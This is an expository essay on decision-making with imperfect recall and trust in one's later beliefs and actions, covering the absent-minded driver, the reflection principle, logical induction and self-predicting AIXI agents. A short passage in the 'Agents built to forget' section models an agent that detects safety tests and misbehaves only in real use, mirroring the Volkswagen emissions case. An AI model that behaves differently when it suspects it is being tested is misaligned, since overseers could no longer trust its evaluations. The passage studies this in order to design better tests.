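Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept that specific assumptions make the puzzle disappear, but doubt that any one set is uniquely right. They ask why a driver should regard a change of action as a one-off when identical circumstances are about to come up again. They think the puzzle is strongest when the driver can't randomise, and in that case the method of Aumann and colleagues has no stable answer. A driver who plans to continue would rather exit, for an expected payoff of 2 instead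 of 1, while one who plans to exit must be at the first junction and would rather continue, for 4 instead of 0.

Wei Dai (2009), in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests that the driver should remember the plan that was best at the start, or work it out again, and carry it out. This works with or without randomising, and the driver doesn't need to estimate which junction they are at. Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so the two sides mostly agree about what the driver should do. They disagree about how to justify it at the junction.

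The agreement between the two stages depends on confusion being mutual, so that if the first junction looks like the second, the second also looks like the first. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Oliver Board drops that assumption and constructs a case in which the best initial plan fails the test at the junction.

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a version in which a program chooses for the driver and offers, at each junction, to replace itself with one that continues with a different fixed probability. A replacement accepted at the first junction also governs the second. If the new probability is 1/3, a driver at a junction expects 1.8 from accepting and 1.6 from refusing. But a driver who always accepted would do so at the first junction and average 1. The best policy is to accept a quarter of the time, which averages 1.375. This beats the original 4/3 because the lasting replacement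 works as a crude memory, making the driver slightly more likely to exit at the second junction than at the first.

### When the driver also slips

Now suppose that the driver does the opposite of what they intend with probability e at each junction. If they intend to continue with probability q, they actually continue with probability

p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + q(1 − 2e).

The driver can make p equal 2/3 by setting q = (2/3 − e)/(1 − 2e). This is possible whenever e is at most 1/3, so slips up to that rate do no harm to a driver who allows for them. When e is exactly 1/3, the driver should always intend to continue, because the slips alone provide all the randomness needed. The table compares this driver with one who can tell the junctions apart and so intends to continue at the first and exit at the second.

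| Chance of a slip | How often the absent-minded driver should intend to continue | Average for the absent-minded driver | Average for a driver who can tell the junctions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 71% | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 20% | 78% | 1.33 | 2.72 |
| 33.3% | 100% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 100% | 1.32 | 1.68 |

Slips can help an absent-minded driver who cannot randomise. If he always intends to continue, his expected payoff is 1 without slips and 1.17 with a 10% chance of slipping at each exit.

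The driver doesn't need a precise estimate of e either. The plan's value is 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so small departures from the best p reduce it very little. A driver who ignores a 10% slip rate and intends to continue with probability 2/3 loses only about 0.003 per trip.

These results depend on the slips being independent. If a single cause reverses everything the driver intends on one trip in ten, always intending to continue is worth 0.9 instead of 1.17. The best randomised policy is to intend to continue about 63% of the time, which is worth about 1.30. A driver who never slips should continue more often than that, and a driver whose slips are independent should intend to continue more often still. An agent that adjusts its policy to allow for errors therefore needs to know whether they share a cause, which is hard for a forgetful agent to find out.

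### Equilibrium with one's other selves

Aumann and colleagues' test for the driver extends to any problem with forgetting. Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by its effects. A policy is a causal-decision-theory (CDT) equilibrium if the agent can never gain by changing its action once while following the policy everywhere else. When the agent doesn't know which point it has reached, it weights each possible point by how often the policy leads there. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to a 2019 paper by Nicolas Lambert, Adrian Marple and Yoav Shoham, which also connected it to equilibria in games played by teams.

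The driver example shows how this test relates to ordinary optimisation. At the first junction, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting. If the driver continues slightly more often at both, the plan's value changes at a rate of (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. This is the slope of the plan's value, 4p − 3p², and it is zero at p = 2/3.

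Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, in general, the CDT equilibria are exactly the first-order optima, the policies where no small change brings a gain in proportion to its size. Every best policy is a CDT equilibrium, but so are some bad ones, just as the ground can be level on a minor hilltop or in a dip.

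An agent can therefore pass the test at every choice and still have a poor policy. Suppose that someone at each junction offers the driver 1.4 to abandon the trip. A driver who plans to refuse, and to continue with probability 2/3, values the trip at 1.6 on reaching a junction and so turns the offer down. Refusing is a CDT equilibrium, but it is worth only 4/3, while always accepting is worth 1.4. An agent that forgets should judge an offer by the payoff from accepting it every time.

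An agent's earlier and later selves can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium. Suppose someone gets 10 if they put their keys in the drawer by the door and later look there, 4 if they use the drawer upstairs both times, and 0 if the two choices don't match. Using the upstairs drawer both times is an equilibrium, because changing only one choice reduces the payoff from 4 to 0. To do better, the person has to change both choices, and the best time to settle on the drawer by the door is before they put the keys away.

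This weakens two standard concepts in game theory, sequential equilibrium and Selten's trembling-hand test. Sequential equilibrium requires every action to be best given beliefs that fit the players' strategies. If a lone agent never forgets, the sequential equilibria among its separate selves lead to exactly the results of its best plans. If it forgets, choosing the upstairs drawer is also a sequential equilibrium, even though it is not the best plan. That choice also meets the trembling-hand test, which considers rare mistakes, because switching drawers would help only if the other self slipped more than two times in seven.

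Piccione and Rubinstein say that the formal notion of sequential equilibrium doesn't apply to an absent-minded agent. The usual rule for forming beliefs assumes that the agent will reach at most one of the points in an information set. The driver may reach both on the same trip, so the probabilities of reaching them add up to 5/3. A CDT equilibrium avoids this problem by using each point's share of visits instead.

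A game between a forgetful agent and an opponent may have no ordinary equilibrium. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit heads or tails in advance and confirm his choice on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. If he contradicts himself, he forfeits. If he always chooses the same side, Alice can beat him every time. If he tosses a fair coin on both occasions, he contradicts himself half the time and wins only a quarter of the games.

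No pair of strategies is stable if Alice and Bob can randomise only at each separate choice. Bob's best reply to anything Alice does is to pick one side and stick to it, and Alice can always exploit that. Selten's method would still accept the fair coin tosses, because he gave each information set its own agent and neither of Bob's two agents can gain alone. But Bob controls both choices, so he could win half the games against a randomising Alice by choosing heads both times. This is why Selten's guarantee of an equilibrium required players who never forget. Bob could solve the problem by tossing one coin before the game and following it both times, but then he would have to remember the result.

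### Agents built to forget

Human forgetting is hard to model because it doesn't follow precise rules, but designers can make software forget according to such rules, and sometimes they want to. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) give an example, taken from Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, of an AI driver assistant that takes over whenever a human driver makes a major error. What the assistant should do next depends on how good the driver usually is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about the driver, so it can't tell how many times it has taken over before.

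The assistant can still learn something about the driver from being in control. Suppose half of drivers are careful and make one major error a year, and the other half are poor and make nine. Nine in ten takeovers then involve a poor driver, so the assistant should be 90% confident that this driver is poor. If stopping the car causes a loss of 4, and handing back control causes a loss of 5 with a poor driver and none with a careful one, the assistant should stop the car. Always stopping causes an average loss of 20 per driver per year, compared with 22.5 for always handing back. An assistant that knew which drivers were careful would stop the car only for poor drivers, with an average loss of 18, so forgetting adds 2 per driver per year.

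The same kind of forgetting arises when several copies of a program run on different devices and can't share information. Forgetting can also be useful in safety tests. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software in some diesel cars detected when the car was being tested. A test works better if the system can't tell it from real use, so the system must also not remember whether it has already been tested.

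In one example from Tewolde and colleagues (2026), an agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. It has a 4/5 chance of being tested first and, if it passes, a 4/5 chance of a second test. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets nothing. Always behaving well is worth 1, and always misbehaving is worth 2 because the agent goes untested a fifth of the time. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. But always misbehaving is a CDT equilibrium, since behaving well just once would be worth only 1.8. An agent that improved its policy in small steps could therefore get stuck always misbehaving.

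### Finding the best policy

Forgetting also makes planning harder to compute. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show this with 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy all of them. They turn this into a decision problem by picking one clause at random and asking the agent for the truth values of the clause's three variables, one at a time. The agent never knows which clause was picked, and with each question it forgets everything except which variable the question is about. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

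An agent that knew which clause it was in could easily satisfy that clause. The forgetful agent must give the same answer about x in every clause, so it can be sure of getting 1 only if its answers solve the whole puzzle. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard. No known method is always fast, and one that was would also solve 3SAT and many other hard problems quickly.

This problem is hard even without absentmindedness, since the agent never faces the same question twice. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) study milder forms of forgetting that allow fast solutions. In one of these, A-loss recall, the agent's confusion always comes from forgetting which action it took at some earlier choice, as with the keys. They extend the fast methods to some problems that can be put in this form by reordering the actions. They can convert any problem without absentmindedness into this form, but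 the result may be exponentially larger.

In other cases, an agent may have to settle for a first-order optimum. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmark problems for decisions with imperfect recall, and tried several algorithms on 61 of them. Some were tests in simulation like the one above. In others, the agent searches a network for groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but must forget every unsuitable person it checks to protect their privacy, so it may check them again. The rest were randomly generated.

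The researchers were mainly interested in regret matching, a family of algorithms that had already done well in two-player games such as poker. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then gives each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after each round. The comparison included ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the policy in the direction of steepest improvement; AMSGrad, a version that adapts its step sizes; and Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes.

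| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value any algorithm found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad converged most often, but the regret-matching algorithms found the best policy more often. They also need no tuning, whereas the researchers tried 27 settings of AMSGrad on each problem and reported the one that converged fastest. On a candidate search with 2.2 million points in its decision tree, AMSGrad took 23 minutes to find a policy with a value of 15.87. Regret matching took almost two and a half hours but found one with a value of 16.36. Gradient descent had reached 16.20 when it reached the four-hour time limit.

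Gurobi finished only on the smaller problems. In the results that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the faster methods found equally good policies whenever Gurobi finished. But on a random problem with 42,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while RM+ settled on one worth 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to a policy arbitrarily far below the best. An agent that relies on these methods should therefore run them from several starting points and keep the best result, because it would probably never learn from its own experience that a better policy existed.

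## Whether to believe what your later self will believe

An agent that can forecast its later choices can often forecast its later beliefs too. Someone about to read a persuasive book may expect to be 90% sure of its thesis by tomorrow. If the book contains good evidence, that forecast is a reason to believe the thesis more strongly today. If the book will persuade them without good evidence, they should ignore the forecast and might do better not to read it.

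### The reflection principle

A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their future selves as experts. With Cr₀ for today's credences and Cr₁ for tomorrow's, his reflection principle is

Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

If you learn that you will be 80% confident in A tomorrow, you should be 80% confident in A today. If you think you are equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident tomorrow, you should be 60% confident today, which is the average.

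Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks this rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that its credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow, but thinks A would be only 60% likely in that case. A bookmaker can offer it three bets, each of which looks fair to the agent at the time:

- Today, the agent sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true. The sale counts only if tomorrow's credence is 0.9.
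- Today, the agent bets 15 cents at even odds that tomorrow's credence will be 0.9.
- If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the agent buys the ticket back for 90 cents.

If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the agent loses 30 cents on the ticket and wins 15 on the side bet. Otherwise it loses only the side bet. Either way it is 15 cents worse off.

In 1991 David Christensen described a case where following the reflection principle would be absurd. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain to take it before tomorrow, the principle requires you to be 99% confident today that you can fly.

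A bookmaker could still make money from someone who rejects this conclusion, by buying from them today, for almost nothing, a ticket that pays if they fly, and selling it back for 99 cents once the drug has taken effect. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher replied that an agent would foresee this and refuse the first bet. Christensen argued that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to agree, just as two people's beliefs don't.

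*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) rejects Christensen's explanation because an agent can't plan without some agreement between its earlier and later selves. Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Incoherent beliefs support bets that would lose no matter what the world was like or what the agent believed. The bets against the LSQ taker lose only because tomorrow's self will overpay for the ticket. They show that today's self expects to become incoherent, which is correct if it really is going to take the drug.

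Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period of dysfunction. He offered a new argument for a more general principle, this time without relying on bets.

### Correcting for faulty updating

Briggs shows that the reflection principle holds for an agent that is certain of two things: that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that the evidence it updates on will be true. Few agents can be certain of either, so Briggs also gives a corrected formula:

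Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D, where

D = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r).

Each W consists of a body of evidence and the fact that the agent ends up with a credence of r. The first bracket is the amount by which r is too high for that evidence. D is the average of these amounts, weighted by how likely each W is once the agent knows it will end up at r.

Suppose an agent has to choose tomorrow between a long road and a shortcut that may be closed. Tonight its credence that the shortcut is open is 0.5. In the morning it will read a traffic report, which is equally likely to support a credence of 0.9 or 0.1. But there is a 20% chance that the agent will read the report wishfully and end up at 0.9 regardless of the report's contents.

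The agent has a 60% chance of ending up with a credence of 0.9. This includes a 50% chance that the report is favourable, in which case 0.9 is correct, and a 10% chance that the agent misreads an unfavourable report. The unfavourable report supports only 0.1, so 0.9 is then too high by 0.8. D is therefore 10/60 × 0.8, or about 0.13. If the agent learns tonight that it will be 90% confident tomorrow, it should be about 77% confident now. A later credence of 0.1 needs no correction, because wishful reading never produces it.

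Briggs applies the formula to a magician, Persi, who will announce the result of a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. You know that he will convince you completely either way. If he says heads, the evidence supports a credence of only 0.95, so if you learn today that you will later have credence 1 in heads, your credence today should be 0.95. For the LSQ taker, D cancels the drug's whole effect, so a forecast that they will be 99% confident doesn't change what they should believe today.

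D can also be zero for an unreliable agent. If a later credence of 0.6 is equally likely to come from evidence that supports 0.9 and from evidence that supports 0.3, the errors cancel and 0.6 needs no correction, although the agent has failed to use much of its evidence.

An agent should also not mistake future learning for future error. Luc Bovens described a scientist who seems to have made a great discovery but knows that most scientists in the same position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Bovens thought the scientist should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs argues instead that the scientist should give the expected doubt full weight now, because the scientist expects it to be a correct response to good evidence.

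Your later self's belief is not a good guide if it results from forgetting. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti tonight but will later remember only that you have it for one dinner in ten. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. For forgetting and other changes for the worse, Spohn (2023) adds a principle in which the later self takes guidance from the earlier one.

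### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility if the agent uses it correctly. Whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done without the information, and it will do something else only if that now looks better. In symbols, with E for each thing the agent might learn and EU for expected utility,

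Σ P(E) × max EU(act | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(act | E).

On the left, the agent picks the best act after learning E, and on the right, it picks a single act in advance. The proof assumes that the agent's later beliefs will be the ones that E supports. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that obeying the reflection principle is enough to guarantee the result.

The wishful reader can do worse with the report than without it. Suppose the shortcut is worth 100 if open and 0 if closed, and the long road is worth 70. Without the report, the agent takes the long road. A perfect reader takes the shortcut after a favourable report, when it is worth 90 on average, and the long road after an unfavourable one, for an overall average of 80. A wishful reader sometimes takes the shortcut after an unfavourable report, when it is worth 10 on average.

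| Chance of wishful reading | What a later credence of 0.9 is worth today | Average after reading, if the long road is worth 70 | Average after reading, if the long road is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

With a 20% chance of wishful reading, the agent should read the report if the long road is worth 70 and avoid it if the long road is worth 80. Reading does harm when the corrected credence in the second column falls below what the agent needs to justify taking the shortcut. If the agent could be sure of applying the correction tomorrow, reading would never make it worse off, but an agent that reads wishfully may also think it doesn't need correcting.

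### News that your own judgement is impaired

So far the agent has foreseen its fault. It may instead learn about the fault only after reaching a conclusion. Suppose a doctor correctly works out a dose at the end of a night shift and is 95% confident in it. A colleague then points out that doctors this tired get such calculations wrong 40% of the time.

Calibrationists think the doctor's confidence should fall to about 60%, in line with the record. Their opponents think it should stay where it was, because the calculation is sound and the numbers still support the answer, whatever is true of tired doctors in general. *Dispossessing Defeat* presents this as a conflict between calibrationism and the attractive view that people should believe what their reasons support, which it calls Reasons Responsiveness.

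The doctor also has to use the judgement in question to assess how reliable that judgement is, as anyone does when estimating their own error rate. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that doubting someone else's competence doesn't raise this problem.

Calibrationists have the better case about which rule to follow. If a right dose is worth 100, a wrong one 0 and a pharmacist's check 70, doctors this tired should ask for the check, because their chance of error exceeds the earlier 30% threshold. A rule of "check only if your sum is wrong" would do better, but no doctor could follow it. Opponents of calibrationism can accept the policy and still maintain that the doctor who got the sum right had sufficient reason to be confident.

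In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth well, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and prove limits on how mistaken someone can reasonably think they are about a subject.

An agent that knows its own credences can never give itself a chance above one half of leaning the wrong way on a yes-or-no question. If its credence in A is 0.7, it leans towards A, so it leans the wrong way only if A is false, which it gives a probability of 0.3. If its credence in A is 0.2, it leans against A and gives itself a 0.2 chance of being wrong. Over ten such questions, it can't expect to lean the wrong way on more than five.

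An agent can still use a hunch that is wrong 80% of the time. If the hunch favours A, the agent should be about 20% confident in A. It can't correct its final opinion the same way. If it learns that whatever it ends up believing will probably be wrong, reversing its opinion only produces another opinion to which the warning applies, so the only stable credence is one half.

Egan and Elga conclude that it is never rational to believe yourself an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disputes this for real people, describing cases in which the belief makes them more rational. The calculation above assumes that the agent knows its own credences and that they are coherent, but people often meet neither condition. Someone who can't stop trusting a bad instinct may be better off believing that they are usually wrong, if the belief makes them seek help.

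### A later self that is good enough

The reflection principle is also too strict for some later selves that deserve trust. Dorst and colleagues consider an agent that is evenly divided between two hypotheses, a and b. The table shows two later selves it might have.

| Later self | Credence in a if a is true | Credence in a if b is true | Average later credence in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
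| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The helpful self is always closer to the truth than the agent is now, so the agent should be glad to let it decide. But the agent shouldn't always adopt its later self's credences, as the reflection principle requires. If it learns that its later credence in *a* will be 0.9, it should become certain of *a*, because that credence arises only when *a* is true. The later self can't draw the same conclusion because it isn't sure what its own credences are.

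Some philosophers respond with a weaker principle, New Reflection, under which, when you learn the expert's opinions, you adopt the opinions the expert would have if it also learned what its own opinions were. But the anti-expert also satisfies this principle. It puts 80% on whichever hypothesis is false, though it would work out the truth if it learned its own credences. An agent that deferred to the anti-expert's actual opinions would lose every even-money bet on a or b.

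Dorst and colleagues propose that an agent defers to an expert if, for every possible decision, it would rather use the expert's opinions than its own. They call this condition Value and prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E₀(X, given that E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E₀ is the agent's estimate today and E₁ is the expert's. In the case of a later self, if you learn that you will estimate X to be at least t, your estimate today should be at least t. Value also rescues part of the argument from sure loss. If a bookmaker has to fix the bets on offer in advance, without adjusting them to what the later self believes, a scheme that guarantees a loss exists only against an agent whose later self fails this test.

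A later self that is certain of its own credences passes the test for every decision only if the full reflection principle holds. The standard is weaker if the agent defers on only one question. Suppose the reader of the traffic report is too cautious and ends up at 0.7 when the report supports 0.9, and at 0.3 when it supports 0.1. Today's self should correct a later credence of 0.7 to 0.9, but it never does worse by letting the later self choose the road. If the long road is worth 60, the cautious reader averages 75. If it is worth 80, the cautious reader always takes it, as today's self would. The wishful reader fails the test because letting it choose does harm when the long road is worth 80. An agent can therefore safely leave such decisions to a later self that underreacts to evidence, but not always to one that overreacts.

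Total Trust doesn't settle the dispute about the tired doctor. Dorst and colleagues show that it allows someone who reasoned well to keep their original confidence, adopt the view that everyone would share after considering their doubts, or end up anywhere in between.

### What a bounded reasoner can prove about its later beliefs

An agent that can't work out everything its beliefs imply can't follow Bayes' rule. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world can't hold even one complete hypothesis about that world, so it has to update in other ways. Such an agent can't meet Briggs's condition of being certain that it will follow Bayes' rule.

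Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner of this limited kind in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical claims while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, until it has time to compute the digit.

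One of its properties is that it expects no net change in its beliefs, so today's probability for a claim approximately equals its expectation of tomorrow's. This falls short of trust, as the table of later selves shows. The anti-expert's average later credence was exactly 0.5, the same as the agent's, yet its advice was always wrong. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same point before introducing a stronger property, the self-trust theorem:

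Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).

Here φₙ is the claim the reasoner considers on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n. Iₙ depends on the probability that the reasoner will give φₙ on a later day f(n). It is 0 if that probability is no higher than pₙ, 1 if it is higher by more than a small margin, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

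Dividing both sides by Eₙ(Iₙ) shows that the reasoner now gives the claim a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on later giving it a probability above 80%. This is Total Trust for a single claim, with a blurred threshold.

The blur is necessary because some claims are about the reasoner's own beliefs, such as "on day n, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". The reasoner learns to give such claims probabilities so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. If today's self knew the exact figure, it would know whether the claim was true, so it couldn't simply copy the figure. If the threshold is 50%, the probabilities approach 50%, which is also the only stable credence for someone who learns that their final opinions are usually wrong.

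The theorem therefore shows that an agent with limited computing power can trust its later beliefs without contradiction. But it gives no date by which the shortfall will be small, and even a small shortfall can matter a lot when the later belief is unlikely. Suppose the reasoner gives only a 1% chance to later being more than 90% confident in a claim. With a shortfall of 0.005, the left side could be as low as 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.004. Supposing that it will be that confident, the reasoner might then give the claim a probability of only 0.004 / 0.01 = 40%.

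The guarantee also applies to infinite sequences of claims that an efficient program can list, so it doesn't determine what the reasoner will believe about a given claim on a given day. Even in the long run, the reasoner's probabilities can look badly calibrated for long stretches when true and false claims come in clusters it can't predict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its average bias disappears on sequences where it can learn the results of its earlier predictions before making the next one.

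The proof also assumes that the later beliefs come from the same procedure, running as designed, so it doesn't cover beliefs distorted by LSQ, a damaged memory or a wishful mood. An agent deciding this afternoon whether to read the traffic report still needs to estimate how often it misreads such reports.

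## Whether to rely on what your later self will do

An agent may trust its later beliefs and still doubt that its later self will act well on them. Wyeth gives a case called "sink or swim", which a forum user known as Diffractor suggested. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink, and it would much rather stay where it is than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't certain it would swim may never jump.

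Suppose staying is worth 70, reaching the other island 100 and drowning 0, as in the earlier choice between stopping and continuing. An agent that gives itself a 40% chance of sinking values the jump at 60, so it stays. If it did jump, it would compare 100 with 0 and swim. Its true error rate is 0, but it never learns this because it never enters the water. A pessimistic forecast is enough to keep it stuck, even without early bad luck.

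### Planning every step or only the next one

The swimmer's caution would be right for Wyeth's clean-up robot, which can misbehave when exposed to radiation. Wyeth calls this action corruption, meaning that something changes the agent's action after the agent has chosen it. In another of Wyeth's examples, the agent's own thinking causes the corruption. Computing too hard overheats its hardware, and it then does things it didn't intend.

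An agent can value an action *a* in two ways, depending on how it treats a later action *b*. If U(a, b) is the utility of doing both, then:

- Planning: the value of *a* is the maximum of U(a, b) over all *b*.
- Predicting: the value of *a* is the sum of P(b | a) × U(a, b) over all *b*.

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, plans all its later actions. It would jump and swim, but also keep sending the robot back into the radioactive room. An agent that plans only its next action and predicts its later ones can learn to keep the robot out, but it may refuse to jump.

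*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a compromise in which agents plan a fixed number of steps and predict what they will do after that. Suppose the crossing takes five strokes and the agent expects a 10% chance of sinking at each one. The jump counts as the first step.

| Steps the agent plans | Value it puts on jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | Stay |
| 2 | 66 | Stay |
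| 3 | 73 | Jump |
| 6 | 100 | Jump |

If the agent would never sink, it does better by planning at least three steps. But if radiation makes it sink one time in ten at each stroke, jumping is worth only 59, and an agent that plans three steps makes a mistake. Wyeth suspects that a tradeoff like this is unavoidable. No fixed number of steps suits both cases, so the agent needs to know which of its later actions it will control.

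### An AIXI that predicts itself

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates these weights as it learns. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward. But it can't consider environments that contain AIXI itself, because no ordinary program can compute what AIXI will do. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", since they reason about the world as if from outside it.

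The obvious remedy, making AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else, can go wrong even in a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that for some sequences of actions, the agent never fully learns this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself.

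Self-reflective AIXI avoids the problem by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses such oracles to construct agents that can predict their own behaviour. Self-reflective AIXI chooses one action at a time, picking the one with the highest expected total reward given its predictions of what will follow, including its own later choices.

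This agent copes well with slips. Wyeth argues that if every action always has some fixed chance of happening by accident, the agent's estimates converge on the right values, and its choices become nearly the best available to an agent that slips. Slips lead the agent to try actions it would not otherwise choose, so a swimmer that sometimes fell in would discover that it usually swims.

It copes less well if something always swaps two of its actions, because an agent that wants the first will select the first and get the second. Wyeth and Hutter had earlier devised a "hardened" AIXI that avoids this by working out, at every step, which actions it really took.

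### Why confidence in yourself may not be enough

If an agent knew exactly what it would do after every possible action, it would only need to plan one step at a time. The swimmer would know it would swim after jumping, so it would value the jump at 100. Wyeth tried to prove that planning one step at a time also works when the agent is only nearly certain of what it will do.

The attempted theorem concerns an environment without randomness. For any ε above zero, there would be a δ above zero such that an agent that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own decision rule has an expected reward within ε of the best possible. In other words, an agent that makes the best choice at each step, and is nearly sure it will go on doing so, should do nearly as well as one that plans everything.

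Wyeth later added a note that the proof is broken. One step assumes the agent doesn't undervalue any action by much, but the agent may badly undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might rescue the result, but doubts the theorem is true as stated.

In the swimmer example, the agent goes wrong by undervaluing the jump. Suppose it is 99% sure that it follows its own decision rule, under which it currently stays on the shore. It assigns the other 1% to a malfunction that would make it jump half the time and, after jumping, sink half the time. To value the jump, the agent works out what to expect given that it jumps. Only a malfunctioning agent would jump, so the probability of a malfunction rises from 1% to 100%, and the jump is worth 50. The agent therefore stays, as it predicted, and would do the same if it were 99.99% sure of following its rule.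 Yet if it did end up in the water and followed its rule, it would swim.

An earlier result has a similar gap. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that separately predicts its environment and its own policy, and also plans one step at a time. As it watches itself choose the best next action, it learns to predict that it will keep doing so. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

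Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but only if it is "sensible off-policy". At any point, there may be a gap between the best the agent could do from there and what it would get by following its policy. The condition requires that no single action be expected to widen this gap much. The swimmer could get 100 from either the shore or the water, but it expects 70 on the shore and 60 in the water, so entering the water widens the gap from 30 to 40. For an agent that hardly discounts the future, this increase breaks the condition. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases, but the swimmer's problem isn't very exotic. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

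Catt and colleagues hadn't shown that Self-AIXI could include its own policy among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which appeared four months after Wyeth's post, constructs agents that can include theirs, so their predictions of their own behaviour become accurate. It also states that, under additional assumptions, agents that plan any fixed number of steps come to match agents that plan everything. Suppose an agent plans five steps and learns to predict that it will go on planning five. When it plans five steps on top of that prediction, it is in effect planning ten, and so on.

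But the predictions become accurate only for situations that arise. The paper warns that an agent may believe any change to its policy would be catastrophic, and never learn otherwise because it never makes a change. The swimmer's prediction that it will stay on the shore is accurate. So this work doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, and none of Wyeth's posts up to August 2026 announces a repair in its title.

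### Distrust that confirms itself

The swimmer is wrong about what it would do in the water, but an agent that distrusts itself can also be right. *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, a forum post, treats a person's selves at different times as players in a game. They all want the same total reward, and each makes its best move given correct beliefs about what later selves will do, yet they can still end up with a poor result. Ulysses had to worry that his later self would want something else, but these selves fail only because they don't trust each other.

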